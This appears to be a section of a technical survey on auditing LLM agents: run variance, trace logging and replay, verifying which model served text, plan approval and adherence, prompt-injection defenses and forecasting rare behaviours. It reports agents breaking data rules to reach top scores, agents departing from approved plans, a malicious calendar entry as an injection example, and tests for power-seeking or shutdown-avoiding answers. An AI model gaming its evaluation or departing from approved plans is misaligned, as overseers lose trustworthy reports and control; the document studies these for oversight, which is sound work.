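Newer models also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications whose requirements keep changing, ran its full evaluation three times for several of them. The standard deviation of the main score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures were exact, detecting a given difference would take about 39 times as many runs with Sonnet or Opus as with Fable, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

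### One task, 52 times

A company that uses an agent usually cares about its own task rather than an average over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) therefore studied a single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The program was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The researchers ran three agents on each of two models 52 times.

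The six averages lay within 0.0095 of one another, while runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. For the differences observed between agents on two models, the formula above gives roughly 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on the other.

Getting a better program took far fewer attempts. Keeping the best of three programs that followed the task's rules raised the median AUC from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.7548. Most of the benefit came from avoiding unlucky runs, since the bad results improved much more than the good ones.

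But choosing the highest score is risky, because in ten of the 312 runs the agent broke the rules on data, for example by training on the file it should have used only for evaluation. Those ten runs include the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the top-scoring program would probably have kept one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how each program used the data and rejected the rule-breaking ones before choosing by score.

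### The same tools with different arguments

Pass rates and AUCs measure results, but reproducibility and auditing also depend on an agent's actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tool calls of six models, each of which ran 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so the first difference between a model's runs of the same task came from the model or its server.

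His first measure compares the order of the tools. If $d(s, s')$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one run's list of tool names $s$ into another's $s'$, the similarity of the two runs is

$$1 - \frac{d(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}.$$

If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the lookup, the lists differ by one deletion and the similarity is 0.67. The second measure compares the arguments at each step by dividing the number of settings the two runs share by the number of distinct settings across both. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different texts share two of four distinct settings, which gives 0.5.

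On average, the similarity was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments. The final messages to the user matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Agreement on arguments was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.72 for precise ones. When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore recommends comparing the first two tool calls with a reference run, but even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so most steps are early ones.

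Agents succeeded more often where their repeated runs agreed on tools. They completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Agreement on arguments showed no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. This holds for his scoring method, which checks only a few key arguments by pattern and ignores most of the wording. If an argument were the amount of a refund, variation would matter a great deal.

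### Equal scores from unequal actions

A grader can give the same score to quite different runs, as τ-bench's check of the final database can. Suppose two runs have to schedule a meeting. One creates the event, and the other creates it and emails everyone in the company. If the grader checks only that the event exists, both pass. Matching scores therefore don't show that two runs took the same actions, unless the grader would have detected the difference.

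Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several articles. The models had three tools for searching, reading and answering. The ten runs on each question contained 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, 38% of the questions had at least four different sequences but a correct answer in most runs. Checking only the answers to those questions would have made the agent's behaviour seem much more consistent than it was.

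Agents can also be consistent but wrong. On between 5.5% and 10% of the questions, they took at most two different sequences of actions and gave a wrong answer in most runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, such cases accounted for 61% of the errors. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which proposes training agents to behave more consistently, likewise treats consistency as independent of correctness. Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the four models, though this left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

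Greedy decoding looked better in his small test of temperature than in the SWE-bench runs. The test ran 20 questions five times each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of each question. At 0.7, it took an average of 1.7 different sequences per question, and its accuracy was 85% at both temperatures. Llama still averaged 2.3 sequences at temperature zero. These runs lasted about five steps, so small differences had much less room to accumulate than in a coding task.

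### Two attempts at a single measure of consistency

Mustahsan and colleagues propose the intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists use for the reliability of tests:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. Two agents with 73% accuracy can have quite different ICCs. If the ICC is 0.66, two runs of the same agent disagree on about 13% of the tasks, and if it is 0.30, they disagree on about 28%. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on simpler tasks and after about 32 on the hardest.

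However, the ICC is hard to compare between agents with different accuracy. Two search agents ran 64 times on the hardest questions of GAIA. The GPT-4o agent solved 6.6%, with an ICC of 0.304, and the GPT-5 agent solved 44.2%, with an ICC of 0.629. The higher ICC was interpreted as a sign of greater consistency, but the reported variances imply that two runs of the GPT-4o agent disagreed on about 9% of the questions and two runs of the GPT-5 agent on about 19%. The GPT-4o agent was more repeatable, mainly because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because it failed almost all the questions at about the same rate, which left little variance between them.

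Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, tried to remove every source of variation except the agent. Their 33 tasks require an agent to pass on items such as access tokens and signed web links unaltered and before they expire. A simulated clock replaces real time, a seed fixes every random element of the task, and the models ran at temperature zero. Across 25 models, 86.6% of the 733 combinations of model and task got the same score in every run, with usually three runs per combination. Most of the rest involved tasks with tight deadlines or limits on the number of requests, where the result could depend on when the agent chose to retry.

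The experiment included no runs with a real clock, so it doesn't show how much of this stability came from fixing the clock. Other figures suggest that 86.6% is not unusual. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, counted 78% of tasks as deterministic for an agent that builds data pipelines. Three runs are also a lenient test of stability, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will get the same score in all three 73% of the time.

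The average also combines very different agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had mixed results on one of the 33 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15. For the seven leading commercial models with full results, 195 of the 231 combinations of model and task had the same score every time, and in 77 of those the agent failed every time. Wang and colleagues call the stable combinations perfectly deterministic, but their count is based on scores, so two runs that passed may have made different requests in a different order. Their software also stores a hash of each run's trace, a short code that changes if the trace does, and comparing these hashes would show how many of the equal scores came from identical runs.

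## Recording and replaying an agent's random choices

Rerunning an agent seldom reproduces a past run, so a developer who may have to explain a run needs to record the agent's choices as it makes them. Some agent frameworks already do this to recover from crashes, using a technique called durable execution. The program saves its progress as it runs and, after a failure, continues from where it stopped. Temporal, a durable execution system, can run agents built with the OpenAI Agents SDK.

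### An agent that crashes halfway

Temporal divides a program into a Workflow, which contains the logic, and Activities, which do anything that involves the outside world, such as reading a database. A process called a Worker runs both, and Temporal's server keeps an Event History, a log of each Activity and its result. According to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent loop runs in the Workflow and every model call is an Activity.

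Take the shop agent whose customer wants to return a water bottle:

1. The customer's message starts the Workflow, and the server stores it as the first event.
2. The Workflow requests a model call. The server logs the request and then the model's reply, which asks to look up the order.
3. The lookup runs as an Activity, and the server logs the order details.
4. The Workflow requests a second model call. The server logs the reply, which asks to file the return.
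5. The Worker crashes before it can request the filing.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains what happens next, using a pizza order as its example. After a timeout (10 seconds by default), the server reschedules the unfinished task. A Worker fetches the history and runs the Workflow code from the beginning with the original input. When the code requests the first model call, the Worker finds that call in the history and returns the stored reply without contacting the model. It does the same for the lookup and the second model call. The history has no event for the filing, so the Worker carries out that step and any that follow.

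The Worker can't simply call the model again, because the same prompt may produce a different reply. The new reply might be a request for the customer to confirm first, and the rest of the history would then contain the results of actions that weren't in that reply.

Workflow code has to make the same requests in the same order each time it runs. Temporal gives an example of how a random number can break this rule. A program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay, it draws 14, skips the timer and requests the next Activity. The history has a timer at that point, so the replay cannot continue.

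A draw that changes on replay can also go unnoticed. Temporal matches an Activity to the history by its type and ID and does not compare its arguments. Suppose a purchasing agent's Workflow uses an ordinary random-number generator to choose between two suppliers, North and South, then passes the name to an Activity that places the order. If the first run draws North and the replay draws South, the Activity still matches. The order went to North, but the replayed Workflow has South in memory. To prevent this, a developer can make the draw inside an Activity or use Temporal's own random-number functions, which give the same result on replay.

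| Part of the agent | Where it runs | What happens on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and handoffs between agents | Workflow | The code runs again |
| Model call | Activity | The Worker returns the stored reply |
| Tool that reads or changes outside data | Activity | The Worker returns the stored result |
| Tool that only calculates | Workflow | The code runs again |
| Web search hosted by OpenAI | Inside the model call | Its effect is already in the stored reply |

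If the crash interrupts an Activity before its result is stored, Temporal runs the Activity again, which could send a refund twice. LangChain's *Durable execution*, which covers a different framework, recommends making such operations safe to repeat, for example by sending the same key with each attempt so that the receiver can recognise duplicates.

A repeated model call returns what Temporal calls "an independently sampled answer". If the developer streams replies to the customer, the customer may see the start of a failed answer that the Workflow never receives. Retries can also distort the record. By default, a model call has 60 seconds to finish. If a model wrote a long plan in 30% of its replies, and each of these took 70 seconds, every long plan would time out and Temporal would retry the call. The replies in the history would then contain only short plans, and an auditor who counted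 them would underestimate how often the model writes long ones.

### Branching from an earlier state

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, saves a snapshot of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, after each step. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint contains the current values, the next step to run and a link to the previous checkpoint.

LangChain uses the word "replay" differently from Temporal. In LangChain's *Use time-travel*, replaying means rerunning everything after a chosen checkpoint, including model calls, which may return different results. A developer can also change the state before continuing, which LangChain calls a fork. In its example, a program writes a joke about socks. The developer goes back to the checkpoint before the joke, changes the topic to chickens, and gets a new joke, while the original history stays intact. Temporal can also fork a run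 by copying the agent's workspace and starting a second Workflow with the same conversation history.

A single fork can show an auditor one thing the agent might have done from a given state, but the auditor needs many forks to estimate how likely that behavior was.

LangGraph also lets the developer decide when to save. In its fastest mode, it saves only when the run ends, so a crash destroys the record of everything since the start. In the middle mode, it saves while the next step is already running, so an agent could send a payment before the choice behind it is saved. The slowest mode saves before the next step starts, and is the one an audit needs. Recording before acting doesn't have to take long. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a system that checked each action and wrote a tamper-evident record of it before executing it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

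### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor may want to know what the agent did, whether the stated model produced those actions, or what else the agent might have done. A record that lets the auditor answer one of these questions may be useless for another.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | A trace of the model's replies, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results |
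| Did the stated model produce the text? | The tokens, the seed and the sampling settings, plus a trusted copy of the model with closely matching numerics |
| What else might the agent have done? | The options at each draw, with their probabilities |

### What the agent did

An auditor without a full trace might be tempted to run the agent again and see whether it reaches the same decision. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, tested how much such a match reveals. In July 2026 he ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. In half of them the agent had to assess a suspicious transaction, and in the other half an error in financial data. For each case he calculated the share of runs that agreed with the most common result. These are the averages over the 96 and 94 cases with complete records, in percent:

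| What he compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5 | 45.0 |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33.3, which means all three differ. The full paths were much closer to complete disagreement than complete agreement, even though the decisions nearly always matched. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order each time and always passed the problem to a human. But in the first run it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. A matching decision on a rerun is therefore poor evidence that the agent saw the same information in the original run.

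A trace is only useful if it is complete, and traces can agree with one another even when they are all incomplete. In a separate test with two small local models, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the traces of 48 runs. The altered traces still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from each. Checking for the tools that a task required detected the deletions in 24 of the 48, since the other tasks did not require any. Comparing the traces with a second record, made by the program that dispatches the calls, detected the deletions in all 48.

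Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *Replayable Financial Agents* that his earlier logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left the temperature out. When decisions varied between runs, the software also rewrote the log with empty lists of tool results, which removed the evidence from the cases that most needed inspection. A log should store the request as the provider received it, because the developer's settings file may not match it.

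Someone may also change a trace deliberately. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) examined the documentation of 11 agent-tracing tools and found none that used cryptography to make changes to stored traces detectable. The paper's system signs and timestamps the record of a whole run, and it detected all three kinds of tampering tested. It can't detect a false record signed by someone who holds the key.

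NovaFabric can also replay a run from stored model replies. It made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because NovaFabric did not also supply stored tool results. Temporal avoids this problem if the developer runs those tools as Activities.

### Whether the stated model produced it

A trace that names a model doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. The provider might have served a compressed version to save money, or its software might have had a bug. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) mention in *DiFR* that some vendors of the open model Kimi K2 matched only 61–72% of a reference version's tool-calling behaviour on a rough measure. They also cite a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens.

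DiFR uses a shared seed to check a provider's text. Like SGLang's sampler, most serving programs add noise generated from the seed to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. A checker with a trusted copy of the model runs the prompt and the provider's answer through it, recreates the noise and finds the winning token at each position. The discrepancy is the winning token's total minus the returned token's total, so it is zero when the tokens match. For example, suppose that at $T = 1$ "refund" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, while "escalate" has a score of 1.9 and noise of 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the checker expects "escalate". If the provider returned "refund", the discrepancy is 0.1, which rounding might explain, though it would not explain a discrepancy of 3.

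The method does not need the deterministic software described earlier. The checker reads the provider's text instead of generating its own, so one mismatch does not cause later tokens to differ. Reading is typically three to five times as fast as generating. With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). Smaller changes, such as compressing only the stored intermediate results, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original. A single tool call is usually too short for this, though a long agent run has enough text. DiFR also works less well when the checker and the provider use different hardware.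 With the largest model and a mixture of GPU types, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

To use DiFR, an outside auditor needs the model's weights and, if the temperature is above zero, the seed. Auditors normally have neither for closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can still compare the recorded model version and settings with what the developer approved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) argues that records must include both the version and the settings, because vendors update hosted models without notice and an auditor without this information cannot explain why a replay diverges.

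### What else the agent might have done

The probabilities at a draw show what else could have happened in the same situation. It is harder to tell what the agent would have done in this particular run if something had been different, such as one sentence of the shop's policy. Running the agent again with the new policy also changes the random draws, so a different action might be due to chance rather than to the policy.

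Counterfactual token generation reuses the sampling noise from the original run and changes only the prompt. If the developer stored the seed, the noise is known. If not, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise consistent with the text the model wrote.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a small example. Token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the model draws A. With the altered prompt, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A fresh draw would give B 30% of the time, but with the original noise the result is always A, because A has become more likely and already won when it was less so. If the change instead lowers A from 0.6 to 0.3, the model still draws A half the time. For two tokens, the chance of keeping a token whose probability changes from $p$ to $q$ is

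$$\min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always favours the token the model originally drew. This can be misleading when the token's meaning depends on the prompt. Suppose the agent answered "A" when option A was a refund, and the altered prompt reorders the options so that A now means refusing the return. The method still favours "A", but choosing it would now reverse the agent's original decision.

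The answer also depends on the sampler. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which then change to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the first draw was B. On replay, a sampler that adds noise to the scores will draw B again. A sampler that divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals may draw a different token, because a random number of 0.6 falls in B's interval before the change and in C's afterwards. Both samplers follow the stated probabilities exactly, so an auditor has to know which one the server used.

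An agent's altered run may also call a tool with arguments that the original run never used, so the trace has no result to return. Khatchadourian therefore recommends deciding in advance how a replay should handle unmatched calls. Under any rule, the rest of the run depends on a simulated reply or a new one from the environment.

### What a log of plans or actions shows

When the scaffold draws among plans or actions, it can log the alternatives directly. An entry might list three plans with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the random number 0.62, and the second plan as the result. An auditor can confirm that the code chose correctly, because 0.62 falls within the second plan's range of 0.5 to 0.8. Over many runs, the auditor can also check that each plan came up about as often as expected from its probability.

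An operator who wanted the third plan could keep drawing until it came up and log only the last draw, and the entry might still look honest. The plan would come up within three tries 49% of the time. The developer can prevent this redrawing by fixing the seed before the run and storing it where the operator can't change it.

As with DORA Explorer, the log leaves out how likely the model was to list each option. If the model lists a refund half the time, and the refund has a probability of 0.4 whenever it is listed, the agent's overall probability of drawing it is 0.2. The log of a run that listed the refund will contain only the 0.4. A log of plan draws also doesn't show whether the agent followed the plan, so checking that requires the trace of its actions.

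### How much there is to record

The 60,000 coding runs described earlier, with about 31 tool calls each, used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* does not define its token count, but the count must include input that the scaffold sent repeatedly, so it is larger than the number of token draws. The scaffolds never shortened the conversation, and two of the models could hold at most 65,536 tokens and the third 256,000. If each token counted once, the average per run could therefore not exceed about 129,000.

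With one model call per tool call, the average call involved about 14,000 tokens. If the conversation grew steadily from a short prompt, its true length by the end was roughly 27,000 tokens. That includes tool results, which the model did not write, so each run probably had fewer than 27,000 token draws.

| Level | Choices in an average run | Size of a log with 20 options per choice |
|---|---:|---:|
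| Tokens | Up to about 27,000 | About 4 megabytes |
| Actions | 31 | About 60 kilobytes |
| Plan | 1, if drawn at the start | About 10 kilobytes |

These sizes assume 8 bytes for each possible token and its probability, 100 bytes for an action and 500 for a plan. Even the token log for all 60,000 runs would take only about 260 gigabytes, so storage is a minor expense. Reviewing 27,000 token choices takes much more work than reviewing 31 actions, and many providers don't return the token probabilities.

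Text alone is not enough to replay tokens, because converting it back into tokens can give a different sequence. *AgentReplay* (2026), which records agent runs to test the speed of serving systems, therefore stores the tokens' ID numbers. It also records the model, tokenizer and sampling settings. A seed takes less space than a list of tokens, but it fixes only the random numbers.

### What European law requires

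Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

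Article 12 does not require runs to be reproducible, and it does not mention seeds or the probabilities of other options. A trace such as Temporal's Event History could supply many of the events that must be logged, though Seyedkazemi Ardebili cautions that qualified people should decide whether records comply. A developer who also wants to show which model wrote the text, or what else the agent might have done, has to record more than the article requires.

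## Foreseeing what an agent will do from its approved plan and from tests

Logs help investigators after something has gone wrong, but to prevent harm, an overseer has to know beforehand what the agent is likely to do. The overseer can predict this by reading the agent's plan before it acts or by testing the agent before anyone relies on it.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs commands to explore a project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made available a mode that skips permission checks. The user can edit the plan or ask for changes. When approving it, the user chooses whether to review every edit or switch to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions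 and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to be prompted by hostile text.

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its plan is a list of steps in plain language, and it starts work only when the user accepts the plan (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If the plan stops working, the agent writes a new one for the user to approve. It also checks individual actions. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks the user before actions labelled "always", runs those labelled "never" without asking, and has a language model decide whether to ask about those labelled "maybe".

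These designs suggest a reason to put randomness in the plan. If a purchasing agent picks a supplier at random while writing the plan, the user can read "order 40 chairs from North" and refuse. The user loses that chance if the plan says only "order 40 chairs" and the agent picks the supplier later, because the user then learns which supplier it picked only after the order is placed.

The argument is too strong, because a user can still refuse a later draw if the agent asks before each action. The plan can also state the draw itself, such as "toss a coin between North and South", so that the user approves both outcomes without knowing which will come up. The user has no say only when the plan omits a draw's options and the resulting action needs no separate approval.

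Approval also depends on whether the user notices faults and whether the agent keeps to the plan. Let $q$ be the share of plans that are harmful, $c$ the chance that the user catches a harmful one, and $d$ the chance that the agent departs harmfully from a good one. If the agent writes a new plan after each refusal, the chance of a harmful run is

$$f + (1 - f)\,d, \qquad \text{where } f = \frac{q(1-c)}{1 - qc}.$$

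With $q = 0.1$ and $d = 0.05$, the chance is 14.5% without review, 10% if the user catches half of the harmful plans, and 5% if the user catches them all, since even perfect review leaves a chance of $d$.

### How closely agents follow a plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in their context. A program counted a plan as followed if every step it could check appeared in the stated order, with extra actions allowed between steps. On household, web and coding tasks, agents followed between 12% and 45% of their plans, depending on the model and benchmark (the abstract gives the lower figure as 22%). On WebArena, a second set of web tasks, they followed 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On one web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of the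 shortest plans, 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of plans with eight to ten.

This standard is strict, since an agent that carried out each step with probability 0.85 would keep a five-step plan only 44% of the time. It is also hard to apply. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with them about as well. The figures show that a plan in the context doesn't bind the agent, but they don't measure how often the agent departs from its plan in harmful ways.

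In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 coding-agent runs, using four models with the same scaffold. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Their compliance score is the geometric mean of the fraction of planned phases that occurred, the fraction that occurred in the right order, and the fraction of the run's phases that belonged to the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} = 0.63$.

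Three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test. GPT-5 mini often did so on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so some departures were sensible. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which suggests that models depart from the plan partly because it loses influence as the context fills up.

Behavior learned in training was harder to override. When the altered plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small usually wrote the test first anyway. An agent may also fail to follow a user's edits to its plan. In Mozannar and colleagues' study of 12 users, four said that Magentic-UI followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't adopted their changes.

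### How often people notice a faulty plan

The evidence on how well people can foresee what an agent will do is mostly indirect. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution helped them fix imperfect plans and errors, but it did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. The researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled them. In some tasks, people's involvement made the plan worse.

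Even a careful reader may be unable to tell from a plan whether it will work. Oota and colleagues had a language model score household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between a plan's score and its success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored well, which limits how strong the correlation could be but also means that an approver sees mostly good-looking plans, whether or not they will succeed.

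Some users don't check an agent closely. One participant in the Magentic-UI study admitted to being lenient with plans because the system was unfamiliar. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a study of 12 people that users are often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. Similar problems arise when people review finished work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

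None of this yields a number for $c$. It does suggest that a developer should not assume it is close to one.

### What a fixed plan guarantees and what it costs

A developer can reduce $d$ by having code enforce the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. In the paper's plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it sees any outside data, and the scaffold then runs only those calls.

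Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that sends an email to John Doe's address with the text still blank. Once the plan is fixed, neither a malicious calendar entry nor an unlucky token sample can add a third call or change the address, because the code runs only the calls in the plan. But either can still put anything into the email, so someone who approves the plan knows who will receive the email but not what it will say. The pattern also gives no protection if the malicious text is in the user's own request, because the model reads that before it plans.

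Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer limits of this kind to relying on confirmation prompts alone, since tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

A fixed plan can go wrong when a step returns something unexpected. For example, it still sends an email if the calendar is empty. Such surprises are common in some settings. On WebGames, a set of 53 small web puzzles, Magentic-UI changed its plan in 52.9% of tasks. This rate is unusually informative about failure because each puzzle reveals a password when solved, so the agent can detect when its plan hasn't worked.

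Oota and colleagues compared a scaffold that followed a fixed plan with one that could revise the remaining steps after each result. Revision had the higher success rate in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the fixed plan did in the other five. The largest gain was 11 points from revision, on household tasks, and 8 points from a fixed plan, on coding. Fixed plans also did better than plans that were only included in the context in nine combinations, tied in one and did worse in two. So enforcing a plan often does not lower the success rate, although it lowered DeepSeek-V4's by 10 points on WebArena.

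The plan can be wrong for the task. Without a plan, the four models in Liu and colleagues' runs together solved 96 bugs that they had failed to solve with the standard plan. That number fell to 31 after the researchers allowed for variation between runs. In the cases they inspected, the agent had written the reproduction test that the plan required, but the test was faulty, and the agent kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Agents still solved more bugs overall with the plan than without it.

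A plan with branches, such as "if the calendar is empty, ask the user", keeps some flexibility, and the user can still approve it in advance. An agent can go further and write a whole program, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list as a separate pattern. Mozannar and colleagues considered programs for Magentic-UI but chose plain steps because users find programs harder to understand. Asking users to approve each revised plan keeps them informed, but three of the 12 participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study found a second approval excessive when they had requested the change themselves.

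### One chance in a million

Testing can reveal behaviour that no plan mentions. Developers rely on it heavily, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some who use coding agents treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests can't guarantee how an agent itself will behave. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance.

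Rare outputs are a problem even when the tests resemble real use. If an output has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in a million uses is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular output on each run, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The developer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

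Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring a probability instead of recording a pass or a failure. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most prompts have tiny values, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes that

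$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test set.

In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold increase in prompts. The formula continues this pattern, so one prompt in 10,000 would be above $10^{-4.5}$ and one in 100,000 above $10^{-3.4}$, or about 1 in 2,400, which is far higher than any probability in the test set.

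Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. When they used the new method to forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

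They also used two-answer questions, asked under 100,000 system prompts, to test for misaligned actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the bad answer's highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the most important cases, where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

The method assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not hold for a determined attacker or a new kind of customer. The tests also covered single answers rather than long agent runs, where each new tool result changes the prompt. The version that takes less compute needs token probabilities, which many served models no longer return. The alternative is to sample repeatedly. In a smaller experiment that did this, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million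 in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

If the scaffold picks at random from a written list of plans, a tester can find some rare outcomes by reading the list. A plan with a probability of 0.001 is as visible there as one with a probability of 0.9, and the code could reject it before the draw. But a plan that the model lists only once in a million runs is still as hard to find as any other rare output.

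### Why temperature zero hides rare outputs

Greedy decoding can still produce bad answers, even though it always picks the likeliest token. The probability of a bad answer depends on the prompt, and greedy decoding produces that answer every time on any prompt where it is the likeliest.

Suppose an agent chooses between a good and a bad action with a single token, and the bad action's log-odds are normally distributed across prompts, with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. On a typical prompt, the bad action has a probability of 1.8%. If a tester samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, the bad action will appear about 28 times. Under greedy decoding, the agent takes the bad action only when its log-odds exceed zero, which happens on about one prompt in 32,000. The same 1,000 tests then have a 97% chance of missing the bad action entirely, but the agent will take it about 32 times in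 a million uses with varied prompts.

Greedy decoding makes the action much rarer in this example, but it also hides the warning signs from tests, because a prompt that gives the action a 49% probability looks as safe as one that gives it 0.01%. Jones and colleagues studied the same situation with two-answer questions, counting the system prompts that raised the bad answer's probability above 0.5. Even when no test prompt did so, they could use the elicitation probabilities to forecast how common such prompts would be, with an average error of a factor of about 11. A tester can sample, or read the token probabilities, even if the agent will later run greedily.

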